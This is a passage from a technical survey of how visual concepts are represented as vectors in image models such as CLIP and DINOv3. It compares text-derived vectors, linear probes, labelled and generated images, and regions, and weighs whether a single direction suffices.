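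Image-only training has a clearer advantage when the concept is one particular thing. At ranking photographs by whether they show the same Oxford landmark, DINOv3 scored 91.4 out of 100 and a CLIP model of similar size scored 57.1. On car models, DINOv3 scored 68.6. A smaller SigLIP model scored 65.7, which rose to 77.2 when it was restricted to the directions of class names. The pattern may arise because captions often give the make of a car but seldom describe the stonework that distinguishes one college from another, though DINOv3 also learned from far more images than CLIP did.

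These results bear on a dispute about whether image averages in CLIP are reliable. CLIP's training compares images with texts but never with other images. *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that similarities between images may therefore be badly calibrated. The paper took photographs of dogs and cats that CLIP classified correctly using text prompts, then used each dog photograph as a query to find other dogs. Some cat photographs still ranked as more similar to the query than some dog photographs.

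Herzog and Wang repeated this experiment with models trained on images alone. The ranking score was 87.1 in CLIP, 81.8 in DINOv2 and 84.3 in DINOv3, so CLIP's lack of image-to-image training can't be the cause. Photos of a dog and a cat on the same lawn are similar in their background. Herzog and Wang acknowledge that they haven't disproved every form of the hypothesis, but this test gives no reason to avoid image averages in CLIP.

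### Which colour belongs to which shape

CLIP's image vectors contain some information that an ordinary caption can't retrieve. A picture of an orange square and a blue triangle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and an orange triangle. To tell the pictures apart, a model has to bind each colour to the right shape.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally*, tested this by giving CLIP a picture, its correct caption and a caption with the colours swapped. They used three sets of computer-generated scenes. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR has pairs of animals, but an animal's colour or texture depends on which side of the picture it is on, so the researchers created PUG:SPARE to remove this clue. CLIP chose the right caption 56% of the time on CLEVR, 51% on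 PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE, where guessing would give 50%.

They then trained linear probes on the image vectors alone. The probe for "cube", for example, had to predict the cube's colour in scenes that also contained another object. The test scenes used combinations of colours and objects that were absent from the training scenes. The researchers trained similar probes on the vectors of the captions. The table gives accuracy on test scenes, in per cent:

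| Scenes | Right caption, original CLIP | Probes on image vectors | Probes on text vectors | Right caption after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58 | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 53 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 | 94 |

The paper compares the CLEVR probes with a chance level of 12%, for guessing one of eight colours. A stricter baseline is the accuracy a probe could reach if the image vector recorded both colours without linking them to objects. The probe could then narrow the answer down to two colours and guess between them. Because the objects share a colour in one CLEVR combination out of eight, it would be right 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56% of the time. The image probes' accuracy of 96% is far above both baselines.

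As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so the control supports the conclusion about images more strongly than the one about text.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary concept detection, the researchers filled scenes with green spheres and red cubes and asked whether a red sphere was also present. Detecting "red" or "sphere" alone doesn't help, because both occur in every scene. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while captions gave only chance accuracy. But image vectors lose some information in crowded scenes. In the colour task, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

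If both kinds of vector contain the right pairing, why does matching them fail? A small example shows how this can happen. Let the first number stand for everything the two captions have in common. Suppose images record the pairing in the second number and texts record it in the third:

| Input | Vector |
|---|---|
| Picture of an orange square and a blue triangle | (2, 1, 0) |
| "Orange square and blue triangle" | (2, 0, 1) |
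| "Blue square and orange triangle" | (2, 0, −1) |

The picture has a dot product of 4 with both captions, so CLIP could only choose between them at random. A probe trained on the images would use the second number and always be right. If we swap the second and third numbers in the caption vectors, the dot products become 5 and 3, and the correct caption scores higher.

Koishigarina and colleagues learned a map of this kind from data. They replaced the usual score x·t with

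x·(At)

where x is the image vector, t is the text vector and A is a matrix. They kept CLIP itself unchanged, and trained A to prefer correct captions over captions with swapped colours. As the last column of the table shows, this recovered most of the loss. It also made the image and text probes more alike. The cosine similarity between their weights had been 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE, and rose to 0.75 and 0.65.

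The improvement on ordinary photographs was smaller. After training on captioned photographs, the map raised accuracy from 63% to 82% in a test of relations between objects, but only from 63% to 69% in a test of their attributes. It also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects. Without swapped captions, accuracy on relations was 59%, lower than the original CLIP's.

Koishigarina and colleagues suspect that CLIP doesn't align the pairings because its training rarely requires it to. A batch of web captions seldom contains both "orange square and blue triangle" and the version with the colours swapped, so a model can pick the right caption from the individual words alone.

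An algebraic argument by Herzog and Wang helps explain what a single caption misses. In a space with d dimensions, an image's dot products with d linearly independent text vectors determine its whole vector. Together, these dot products therefore contain everything a linear probe could use. A text-derived concept vector uses only one of them, and the caption's direction may not be the one that separates the images.

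Text vectors still contain the concept "orange square", but in a direction that doesn't match the images. Correcting this requires images, either labelled ones for a probe or captioned ones for the map.

### Ambiguous words and misleading backgrounds

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, compared CLIP's text prompts with linear classifiers trained on its image vectors. They looked for images that received a high score for the wrong ImageNet class, and used a sparse autoencoder to identify the features responsible. They found 232 failures of four kinds:

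- 76 involved words with several meanings, such as "crane" for a bird and a machine.
- 78 involved compound names, such as "Egyptian cat".
- 57 involved spurious correlations, in which something that often accompanies the class raises the score.
- 21 involved writing in the image.

They then measured how well each method separated true examples of the class from these misleading images. The classifiers trained on images did much better with ambiguous words and writing, but text prompts were more robust to spurious correlations. Larger CLIP models did better with both kinds of images. Longer descriptions helped most with writing. Putting the class name into a template such as "an image of" also helped with writing, but helped less with words that have several meanings.

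The test images favour the classifiers, because the researchers found most of the failures by looking for mistakes made by text prompts. This selection partly explains the poor results for text on ambiguous words. The advantage of text on spurious correlations is more convincing, since it appeared despite the selection.

That advantage probably comes from the variety of CLIP's training data. A set of 50 car photographs may show cars almost only on roads, while captions that mention cars are also paired with pictures of showrooms, museums and toy shelves. A text-derived vector still carries associations from those captions, but it doesn't add the accidental background of a small image set.

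### Concepts that nobody thought to name

Computing a text-derived vector requires knowing which concept to describe. Dreyer and colleagues demonstrate this limitation using a version of CLIP made for skin photographs. They trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma and found that it treated a reddish background as evidence against the disease. Increasing the red in the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other images from 68.1% to 82.8%.

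"Red" is a common word, but someone would have had to suspect the background colour before using it. The researchers found an autoencoder feature that responded to the colour. They estimated its direction from images in which the feature was strongly or weakly active, then added random amounts of this direction to the image vectors during training. The loss of accuracy on melanomas fell from about 21 points to 5. This is good evidence about the model's behaviour, because changing the red in the images changed the predictions.

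In an ordinary CLIP model, many autoencoder features matched none of the roughly 21,000 names in a large ImageNet vocabulary. Some of these features responded to clip art, video-game graphics, watermarks or car logos. People have words for these things, but the vocabulary didn't include them. A larger vocabulary would help, but someone would still have to choose which words to include.

Other visual themes are harder to put into words. In *Concept Retrieval*, Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025) look for them using only images. Their method collects a query picture's neighbours in the model's space. It then looks for a neighbour whose similarities to the others fall into two clearly separate groups, and takes the images more similar to that neighbour as examples of a shared concept. To find another concept, it finds the main directions of variation within this group, subtracts them from related images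 and repeats the search.

Nizan and colleagues used this method to find 21 sets of images, starting from seven photographs, and showed the sets to 32 people. They report that 95% recognised a common concept within the sets, and 79% considered it at least partly present in the original photograph, compared with 33% for a random photograph. When the researchers instead retrieved images that contained some of the same objects, 41% found them relevant. So people could recognise themes that a list of objects doesn't capture.

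This is evidence of agreement with human judgement, but the study doesn't compare the image-based concepts with phrases that describe them. It also uses a text-aligned model to compute the image vectors, so captions may have helped to organise the space. The method works poorly for very rare concepts because it needs enough examples in the collection to form a separate group.

### Labels from people and from models

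Researchers can also use text to label images instead of deriving the vector from text directly. A model marks which images contain a concept, and researchers use those labels to train a probe or average activations. The resulting vector is computed from images, but the labelling model determines what counts as the concept.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such labels with human ones. They used computer-generated shapes (Shapes3D), celebrity faces (CelebA) and birds (CUB). The labellers were CLIP, Grounding DINO, which locates objects from a description, and LLaVA, a multimodal language model. The table gives precision, the share of a labeller's positive labels that are correct, followed by recall, the share of true positives it finds. Both are averages, in per cent:

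| Labeller | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

Grounding DINO's labels for birds closely matched people's, but none of the labellers did well on simple coloured shapes. Debole and colleagues reason that the models must have learned basic colours and shapes, and think they did poorly because the generated pictures look unlike their training images. All three labellers are much weaker than current multimodal models, so a current model could probably label these images better.

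The researchers then used the labels to train concept bottleneck models. The model trained on human labels ranked images by concept most accurately on all three datasets. Its concepts were also the least mixed with one another. The model trained on Grounding DINO's labels came closest on birds, where those labels were good.

Accuracy on the final task was a poor indicator of bad concepts. On CelebA, where the task was to predict gender, all the models trained on machine labels did at least as well as the one trained on human labels.

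However, on the bird data, the model trained on human labels had more leakage than any of the others. Leakage is the researchers' term for information about the class that the concept scores contain but the true concept labels don't.

A labeller's mistakes can change the direction of a concept vector if they aren't random. In the earlier example with cars and roads, the positive examples had an average activation of (1, 0.8), the negatives had (0, 0.2), and the difference of means was 31 degrees from the reference direction. Suppose a fifth of the positive examples have no car. If these are typical negative images, the difference of means becomes shorter but stays at 31 degrees. If they are all empty roads, with an activation of (0, 1), the positive average becomes (0.8, 0.84) and the difference of means becomes (0.8, 0.64), which is 39 degrees from the reference direction. A labeller that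 confuses cars with their surroundings makes this second kind of mistake, and using more images won't correct it.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) records which concepts appear in each image and, separately, how closely each concept is related to the image's caption or class name. Keeping these records separate could help to detect such mistakes. For example, "wheels" is closely related to "car" even when the photograph shows only the roof. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) proposes using a small number of human annotations to refine concepts supplied by a model. This seems a sensible use of limited labelling time, especially if people check images that show the concept without its usual surroundings or the surroundings without the concept.

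### What words do well

Text is often good enough to represent a concept, and using it takes almost no work. A text encoder can produce vectors for thousands of concepts in one run, including concepts that nobody has collected photographs of. However, the training captions must have mentioned a concept often enough for the model to learn it.

There is also evidence that words carry visual content inside models that combine an image encoder with a language model. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* starts with the activation for a word in Gemma 3 and optimises an image until its activation points in the same direction. The paper then asks GPT-5 what the image shows. For images made from first-layer activations, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons, although there were only four seasons, when the question named the category, such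 as "What animal is in the image?" Without that hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. A failure could be due to the optimisation, so the result is a lower limit on how much visual content the words carry.

For predicting what a text-aligned model does, vectors that start from words can work very well. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), each column of a matrix A begins as the text vector of a concept such as "has feathers". Training then adjusts the columns to reproduce CLIP's predictions, while a penalty keeps them close to the original words. The score for image vector x and class vector t is

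(Aᵀx)·(Aᵀt) = Σⱼ (aⱼ·x)(aⱼ·t)

where aⱼ is the vector for concept j. Each term shows how much that concept contributes to the score. The method needs no concept labels.

Ozdemir and colleagues held back a fifth of the classes during training and tested the method on all of them. They combined accuracy on the training and held-back classes using the harmonic mean. On four of the five datasets, the result was within about one point of CLIP's. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, for instance, the method scored 68.2%, CLIP 69.3% and SpLiCE 38.9%. On the full ImageNet, the gap to CLIP was five points.

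But reproducing CLIP's predictions doesn't prove that the concepts have the right names. The score can also be written as x·(AAᵀt). If AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the ranking of classes is exactly CLIP's, whatever the columns of A represent. A large enough set of random directions comes close to meeting this condition. Ozdemir and colleagues observed a related trade-off. When they gave more weight to reproducing the predictions, accuracy stayed high but unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations, and when they kept the vectors very close to the words, accuracy on the familiar classes fell from 70% to 38%.

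Results also depend on how researchers use the words. In Zhou and Gerych's detection test, SpLiCE had an average AUC of 0.536, barely above chance, compared with 0.907 for the difference of means. But the two methods used different encoders, and SpLiCE is meant for describing whole images, so the comparison is weak evidence about simple text-derived vectors.

### Generated images

Researchers can combine text and images by giving a concept's name to an image generator and computing the vector from the activations those pictures produce. This also works for image models without a text encoder, and it doesn't require a map from CLIP.

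In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested how well generated pictures can replace photographs. They chose 41 concepts, including textures such as "striped", materials such as leather, and objects such as pens. For each concept, they made 200 pictures with each of three generators: Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1. They computed differences of means in four convolutional networks, once from the generated pictures and once from photographs.

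The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. The similarity varied widely between concepts. With Stable Diffusion, it was 0.89 for "cloister" but only 0.28 for "cast iron". It also varied between generators. For "chequered", it was 0.66 with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with Flux.

Generated pictures of a concept were also less varied than photographs. In CLIP's space, photographs of the same concept had an average similarity to one another of 0.74, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for generated pictures. Vectors from different sets of generated pictures therefore agreed closely, even when the sets were small. This agreement could make a researcher overconfident, because a generator that always draws the same kind of stripe will produce a stable vector for that kind of stripe rather than for stripes in general.

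A vector from generated images could in principle isolate the concept better than one from photographs, so low similarity between the two isn't necessarily a fault. The photograph vector may include the concept's usual surroundings, whereas the prompts for the generated images asked for the concept to dominate the image or have little background behind it.

The removal test is evidence against this explanation, though not conclusive. Astolfi and colleagues used an image editor to remove each concept from pictures of a related class, such as grass from pictures of golf balls, and measured how much the concept's importance for the class fell. The average fall was 0.031 with vectors from photographs and between 0.013 and 0.016 with vectors from generated pictures. With photographs, when importance fell more, the probability of the class also tended to fall more, which suggests that the edits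 removed something the networks used.

But an editor that removes grass may also change the lighting and background. A vector that partly encodes lighting or background would respond more strongly to the edit, so a larger fall doesn't always mean a better vector. The results also varied so much between concepts that the averages are a poor guide to any single concept.

A researcher could also use the same editor to remove the concept from copies of ordinary photographs, then average the differences in activation between the originals and the edited copies. This would resemble the controlled tests in which Pahde and colleagues stamped a date on skin photographs, and it could extend them to concepts that are hard to add by hand. The method would depend on the editor leaving everything else unchanged, which the researcher could check by measuring whether scores for other concepts change.

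### Choosing a source

The best starting point depends mostly on what could go wrong with each source:

| Situation | Start with | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A common object or attribute with a clear name, and few labelled images | Text | Whether pictures containing the written word score highly |
| A word with several meanings | Photographs, or a longer description | Whether examples of the other meaning score low |
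| An attribute that must belong to a particular object | A probe on labelled images | Scenes with the attributes swapped |
| A pattern found in a model's errors or in a dataset | Photographs that show the pattern | Whether adding or removing it changes the output |
| Labelled images that all have similar backgrounds | Text | The usual background without the concept |
| A rare concept in a model without a text encoder | Generated images | A few real photographs of the concept |

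Whether images or text work better also depends on the number of labelled images. With one or two examples per concept, a clear name is usually more informative than the pictures. With 16 or more varied examples, photographs worked as well as the word even in the easy case of cats and dogs, and they should work better where the word is ambiguous. Variety matters more than the number of images, because a large but uniform collection doesn't have this advantage.

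The choice between images and text also depends on what the vector is for. A text-derived vector is a filter, like a probe vector, so even one that ranks images well may be a poor choice for measuring or removing a concept. For those uses, photographs with the concept added or edited out are the better source, if they are available.

When both a word and photographs are available, it helps to compute a vector from each and look at the images on which the two vectors disagree most. For example, if the concept is the bird called a crane and only the text-derived vector gives construction machines a high score, the problem is that the word "crane" is ambiguous. If the image-derived vector gives empty lakes a high score, the photographs of cranes need more varied backgrounds.

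## Is one direction enough to represent a concept?

Probes, averages and text-derived vectors all represent a concept as a single direction. This assumption, the *linear representation hypothesis*, can mean two different things.

The weaker claim is that a linear rule can read the concept off the activation. There is a vector **w** and a bias b such that w·a + b is above zero for nearly all images with the concept and below zero for nearly all images without it. The stronger claim is that the model stores the concept as one direction. Adding the concept to an image then changes the activation by the same vector **u**, whatever else is in the picture:

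a(image with the concept) = a(same image without it) + u

The first claim can hold without the second. Suppose plain horses and plain shirts both have the activation (0, 0). Adding stripes to a horse changes it by (1, 2), and adding stripes to a shirt changes it by (1, −2). The first neuron alone detects stripes perfectly. With equal numbers of horses and shirts, the difference of means is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with either actual change. Removing this direction from the activations leaves the striped images at (0, 2) and (0, −2) and the plain ones at (0, 0). A linear classifier can no longer fully separate striped images from plain ones, but checking whether the second neuron is far from zero still identifies every striped image.

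Detection therefore needs only the weaker claim. Measuring or removing a concept with a single vector relies on the stronger one.

### When a flat boundary fails

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that a flat boundary may not separate a network's activations for images that show a concept from its activations for images that don't. A network trained to recognise animals has to separate tigers, zebras, lions and cows, but it doesn't have to put the two striped animals on one side of a flat boundary and the other two on the other side.

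Suppose tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three. But the average of the striped animals and the average of the plain ones are both (0, 0), where there are no images. The difference of means is therefore zero, and the best linear probe for stripes gets only three of the four animals right.

With an uneven mix of positive examples, the difference of means can score some positive images below negative ones. If 90% of the striped examples are zebras, the difference of means becomes (−0.8, −0.8), and tigers score lower than lions and cows. The AUC is therefore worth calculating separately for each kind of positive example.

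The probe's failure depends on the layer having few dimensions. With three neurons, the four groups would normally form the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any two corners from the other two. In general, d neurons can separate up to d + 1 tight groups in any combination, unless the groups lie in a flatter arrangement. Under neural collapse, the averages of four classes form a regular tetrahedron, so they couldn't form a square. In a layer with 768 neurons, a linear probe should rarely fail on a concept made of a few tight clusters.

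### Replacing the direction with a region

Vectors are still the standard way to represent concepts. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) lists only a few exceptions, including regions and hierarchies of vectors.

Crabbé and van der Schaar use a region, which they call a *concept activation region*. They start with a kernel κ, a function that is large for two nearby activations and shrinks as they move apart. The concept's density at an activation **a** is

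ρ(a) = average of κ(a, p) over positives p − average of κ(a, n) over negatives n

and the concept's region is wherever this density is positive. In the animal example, with κ equal to e raised to minus half the squared distance, the density is 0.51 − 0.14 = 0.37 at the tigers and zebras, and −0.37 at the lions and cows. The region has two separate parts, which no single direction could describe. Calculating the density means comparing each new activation with every example, so in practice they train an SVM with this kind of kernel, which needs only some of the examples.

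Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. On new examples, the kernel SVM was substantially more accurate than a linear probe, especially in later layers. They attribute this to the number of neurons in a layer, since linear separation becomes harder when that number is close to the number of examples.

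They also replaced the TCAV score with the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. Across classes and concepts, the correlation between this share and the true share of images containing the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for the TCAV scores. But this comparison favours the region, because TCAV measures how the output responds to the concept, not how often the concept occurs. A network's output may not depend on a concept that is present in every image of a class. A fairer comparison would use the share of images that a linear probe labels as positive.

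A region can be used to detect a concept, but it doesn't provide a single vector to subtract or step along, because the direction in which the density rises varies from one activation to another.

### Nonlinear probes on newer models

If concepts often had complicated shapes, nonlinear probes should detect them better than linear ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this with a kernel SVM like the one used for concept activation regions, and with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that classifies tabular data. On the CelebA attributes, both nonlinear probes matched the linear SVM's average AUC in DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP. On skin lesions in DINOv2, all three probes reached 0.91. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the linear and nonlinear probes.

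This is good evidence that the weaker claim holds in the final layer of these models, and it is more relevant to current practice than the 2022 result, which came from older or much smaller networks. But the evidence doesn't cover earlier layers, and the probes had at most 1,000 training images per concept, so they could have missed a nonlinear pattern that takes more data to learn.

The result doesn't show how the network stores concepts, and it doesn't extend to the difference of means, which detected the CelebA attributes less well. For detection, it is sensible to train a linear probe first, then check it against a kernel SVM trained on the same images. If the kernel SVM does clearly better on new images, one direction isn't enough.

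### Clusters within a concept

A concept can have several clusters even when a linear probe detects it well. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, looked for these clusters by computing a separate vector for each image, weighting a layer's channels so that the combined map matched the outline of the object in that image. They then clustered the vectors. They did this for six networks, mostly using everyday photographs of people, vehicles and animals.

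In the two object detectors, the vectors for "car" formed clusters for near, mid-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had only the near and mid-distance clusters, possibly because their training photographs mostly show large objects. Concepts also overlapped, with more than 20% of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonging to a different concept. Cars, buses and trucks were often mixed, partly because the label "truck" covered vans, pickups and articulated lorries.

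Some clusters probably reflect the surroundings more than the object. Each vector separates an object from the background of one image, and the vectors for "person" formed groups for tennis, skiing and surfing.

The researchers averaged the vectors within each cluster and used the best-matching average to outline objects in new images. This was about as accurate as *Net2Vec*'s single trained vector, or slightly better. Averaging all the image vectors into one was worse than training one vector on all the images. So a single trained vector represents a concept with several clusters fairly well, but a single average loses detail. For a varied concept such as cars, separate averages for near and distant examples are a reasonable alternative to a trained vector.

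### Fitting a shape to the examples

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, describe a concept by a shape fitted to its positive examples. The *capsule* is a cone with limits on the length of the activations inside it:

1. Scale each positive activation to length 1, average the results, and scale the average to length 1. This is the axis.
2. Find the example furthest from the axis in angle. This sets the width of the cone.
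3. Record the lengths of the shortest and longest original activations. These are the inner and outer limits.

They chose 1,000 visual concepts from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled boxes around objects and regions. For each concept, they took the 100 images in which the concept's box filled the largest share of the picture, fitted a capsule to 50 of them and tested it on the other 50. The capsules contained about 94% of the test images.

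This figure follows almost entirely from the procedure. If 51 images come from the same source, each is equally likely to be the furthest from the axis, so a new image has about a 1 in 51 chance of falling outside the cone. It has the same chance of being the shortest and of being the longest. The expected coverage is therefore about 1 − 3/51 = 94% for any set of images, whether or not they have a concept in common. The same reasoning accounts for the results with simpler shapes:

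| Shape | Number of limits | Expected coverage | Measured coverage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone only | 1 | 0.98 | 0.975 | 0.578 |
| Length limits only | 2 | 0.96 | 0.962 | 0.514 |
| Capsule | 3 | 0.94 | 0.943 | 0.583 |

*Disentanglement* is the share of images inside the shape that contain the concept. Half of the tested images contain it, so 0.5 is chance. The averages in the table include concepts in text, which were easier to separate. For visual concepts, disentanglement was between 0.50 and 0.55. The best result, from a CLIP model, implies that about 77% of the images without the concept also fell inside the capsule.

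The concepts may still be separable in these models. A capsule uses no negative examples, and its axis is close to the raw mean, which includes whatever all images share. One unusual example can also make the cone much wider. The table suggests that direction matters more than length, because adding the length limits to the cone raised disentanglement by only 0.005.

Capsules are more useful for examining how the examples are distributed. For "stripes" in layer 12 of CLIP, the number of examples inside the cone rose sharply twice as the cone widened, with a flat stretch in between. Tang and colleagues interpret this as two clusters. But the curve depends only on each example's distance from the axis, so two clusters at the same distance would produce a single rise. Comparing the vectors of individual images, as Mikriukov and colleagues did, is a more direct way to look for clusters.

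### Why generalisation might require directions

There is also a theoretical argument for the stronger claim. A model often meets familiar concepts in combinations that were absent from its training data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what activations must look like if linear probes are to handle every such combination. They set three requirements:

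- The probes must be able to represent every combination of concept values.
- Probes trained on a permitted selection of combinations must classify all the others correctly.
- Training on a different permitted selection must not change the probabilities that the probes assign.

For concepts with two values each, they prove that activations meeting these requirements are sums of one vector per concept, and that the changes produced by different concepts are perpendicular. The proof assumes logistic probes trained by gradient descent, which approach the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. It covers any selection of just over half the combinations, as well as selections made up of a starting combination plus one variation of it for each concept.

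An example shows why the angle matters. Suppose changing a shape from blue to red adds (2, 0), and changing it from a circle to a square adds (0, 1). The four combinations form a rectangle, and widest-gap probes trained on any three corners classify the fourth correctly. Now suppose the change to a square adds (1, 1) instead. The direction of the probe for "red" then depends on which combination is missing from training. Without the red square, the probe points along (1, −1). Without the blue square, it points along (1, 0), and the blue square lies exactly on its boundary.

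When the requirements hold, a probe vector, a difference of means over all combinations and the reference direction all point the same way. The choice between a probe and an average would then affect only how much data is needed.

But the third requirement is very strict. In the second example, the probe trained without the red square still classifies it correctly, even though the changes aren't perpendicular. The theorem therefore describes an ideal model and doesn't prove that existing models store concepts this way.

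Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing models come to representing images as sums of concept vectors. They averaged the activations of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models for each concept value in three sets of controlled images, then calculated how much of the variation the sums of these averages explained. They used only the part of the activations that linear probes use, and rescaled it so that a few dominant directions couldn't inflate the result. The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for the random baseline. Models in which the sums explained more of the variation also classified unseen combinations more accurately. The changes in activations for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

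Existing models therefore only partly reach the ideal, with about half of the variation still unexplained. Some concepts also need more than one direction. Concepts with a range of values, such as size and position, typically needed up to four, and those with separate categories, such as shape, needed more. For these concepts, examples spread over the whole range are a better starting point than one positive and one negative group.

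The paper also proves that linear classifiers need at least as many dimensions as concepts to classify every combination of concepts perfectly, so 768 numbers can support at most 768 freely varying concepts. This is compatible with superposition, which allows many more concepts as long as only a few occur in any one image.

### Attributes that belong to objects

The compositional argument treats each image as one list of concept values, which doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape. A sum of concept vectors can't represent this either, because the vectors for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" add up to the same total whether the square is red or blue. Yet Koishigarina and colleagues used probes to recover the right pairings from CLIP's image vectors.

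Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, explain this by showing that a scene's vector is roughly a sum of *object* vectors. They estimated the vector for an object, such as a red cube, by averaging over scenes that contained it. In one set of two-object scenes, sums of object vectors explained 84% of the variation in CLIP's image vectors, while sums of concept vectors explained 71%. For both figures, they computed separate averages for each position in the scene. On CLEVR, subtracting one object's vector and adding another's almost always produced a vector that matched the intended new scene.

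The researchers then subtracted the concept vectors from each scene and trained new linear probes on what remained:

| Vectors subtracted from CLIP's image vectors | Accuracy on concepts | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Concept vectors | 5% | 85% |
| Object vectors | 2% | 1% |

The fall to 5% is partly a result of the method, because subtracting each concept's average removes the differences that a linear probe relies on. The second column is more informative. If a probe can still identify a red cube, the activation still contains the colour red, even though a linear probe for "red" fails. After removing a concept, researchers should therefore also test whether a probe can identify objects that have it, or use a nonlinear probe. CLIP's training alone doesn't explain why objects remain identifiable, since object accuracy in an untrained network fell only from 71%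 to 66%.

The researchers then tested whether the vector for a red cube can be predicted from "red" and "cube". They trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of concepts, and tested them on scenes made of objects absent from training. The predictions usually contained the right individual concepts, with over 80% accuracy once training included more than 30% of the possible objects. For image encoders, however, accuracy on whole objects never exceeded 20%. Other kinds of predictor gave similar results. CLIP seems to form the vector for each combination differently, without a simple general rule.

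A model can avoid this limit and still represent a scene by one vector. When the researchers trained new models on artificial scenes, the models could recognise unseen objects almost perfectly. With 400 possible objects, this required training on about half of them, and with 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. The vectors in these models fitted a formula that multiplies concept vectors as well as adding them.

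Multiplication can distinguish a scene with a red square and a blue circle from one with a blue square and a red circle, because the products depend on which color is paired with which shape. Suppose red and square are +1, and blue and circle are −1. Adding all four values gives 0 for both scenes. Multiplying the two values within each object and then adding the products gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the first scene and −1 − 1 = −2 for the second.

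All these experiments used synthetic scenes or data, because no collection of ordinary photographs covers enough combinations. They still suggest that, in pretrained models such as CLIP, adding property vectors can work when a picture has one main object, as in Zhou and Gerych's retrieval test. To detect a red cube among other objects, it seems better to train a probe on scenes with red cubes, using scenes with red spheres and blue cubes as negatives. To add or remove a red cube, the average activation over scenes that contain red cubes seems better than the sum of the "red" and "cube" vectors.
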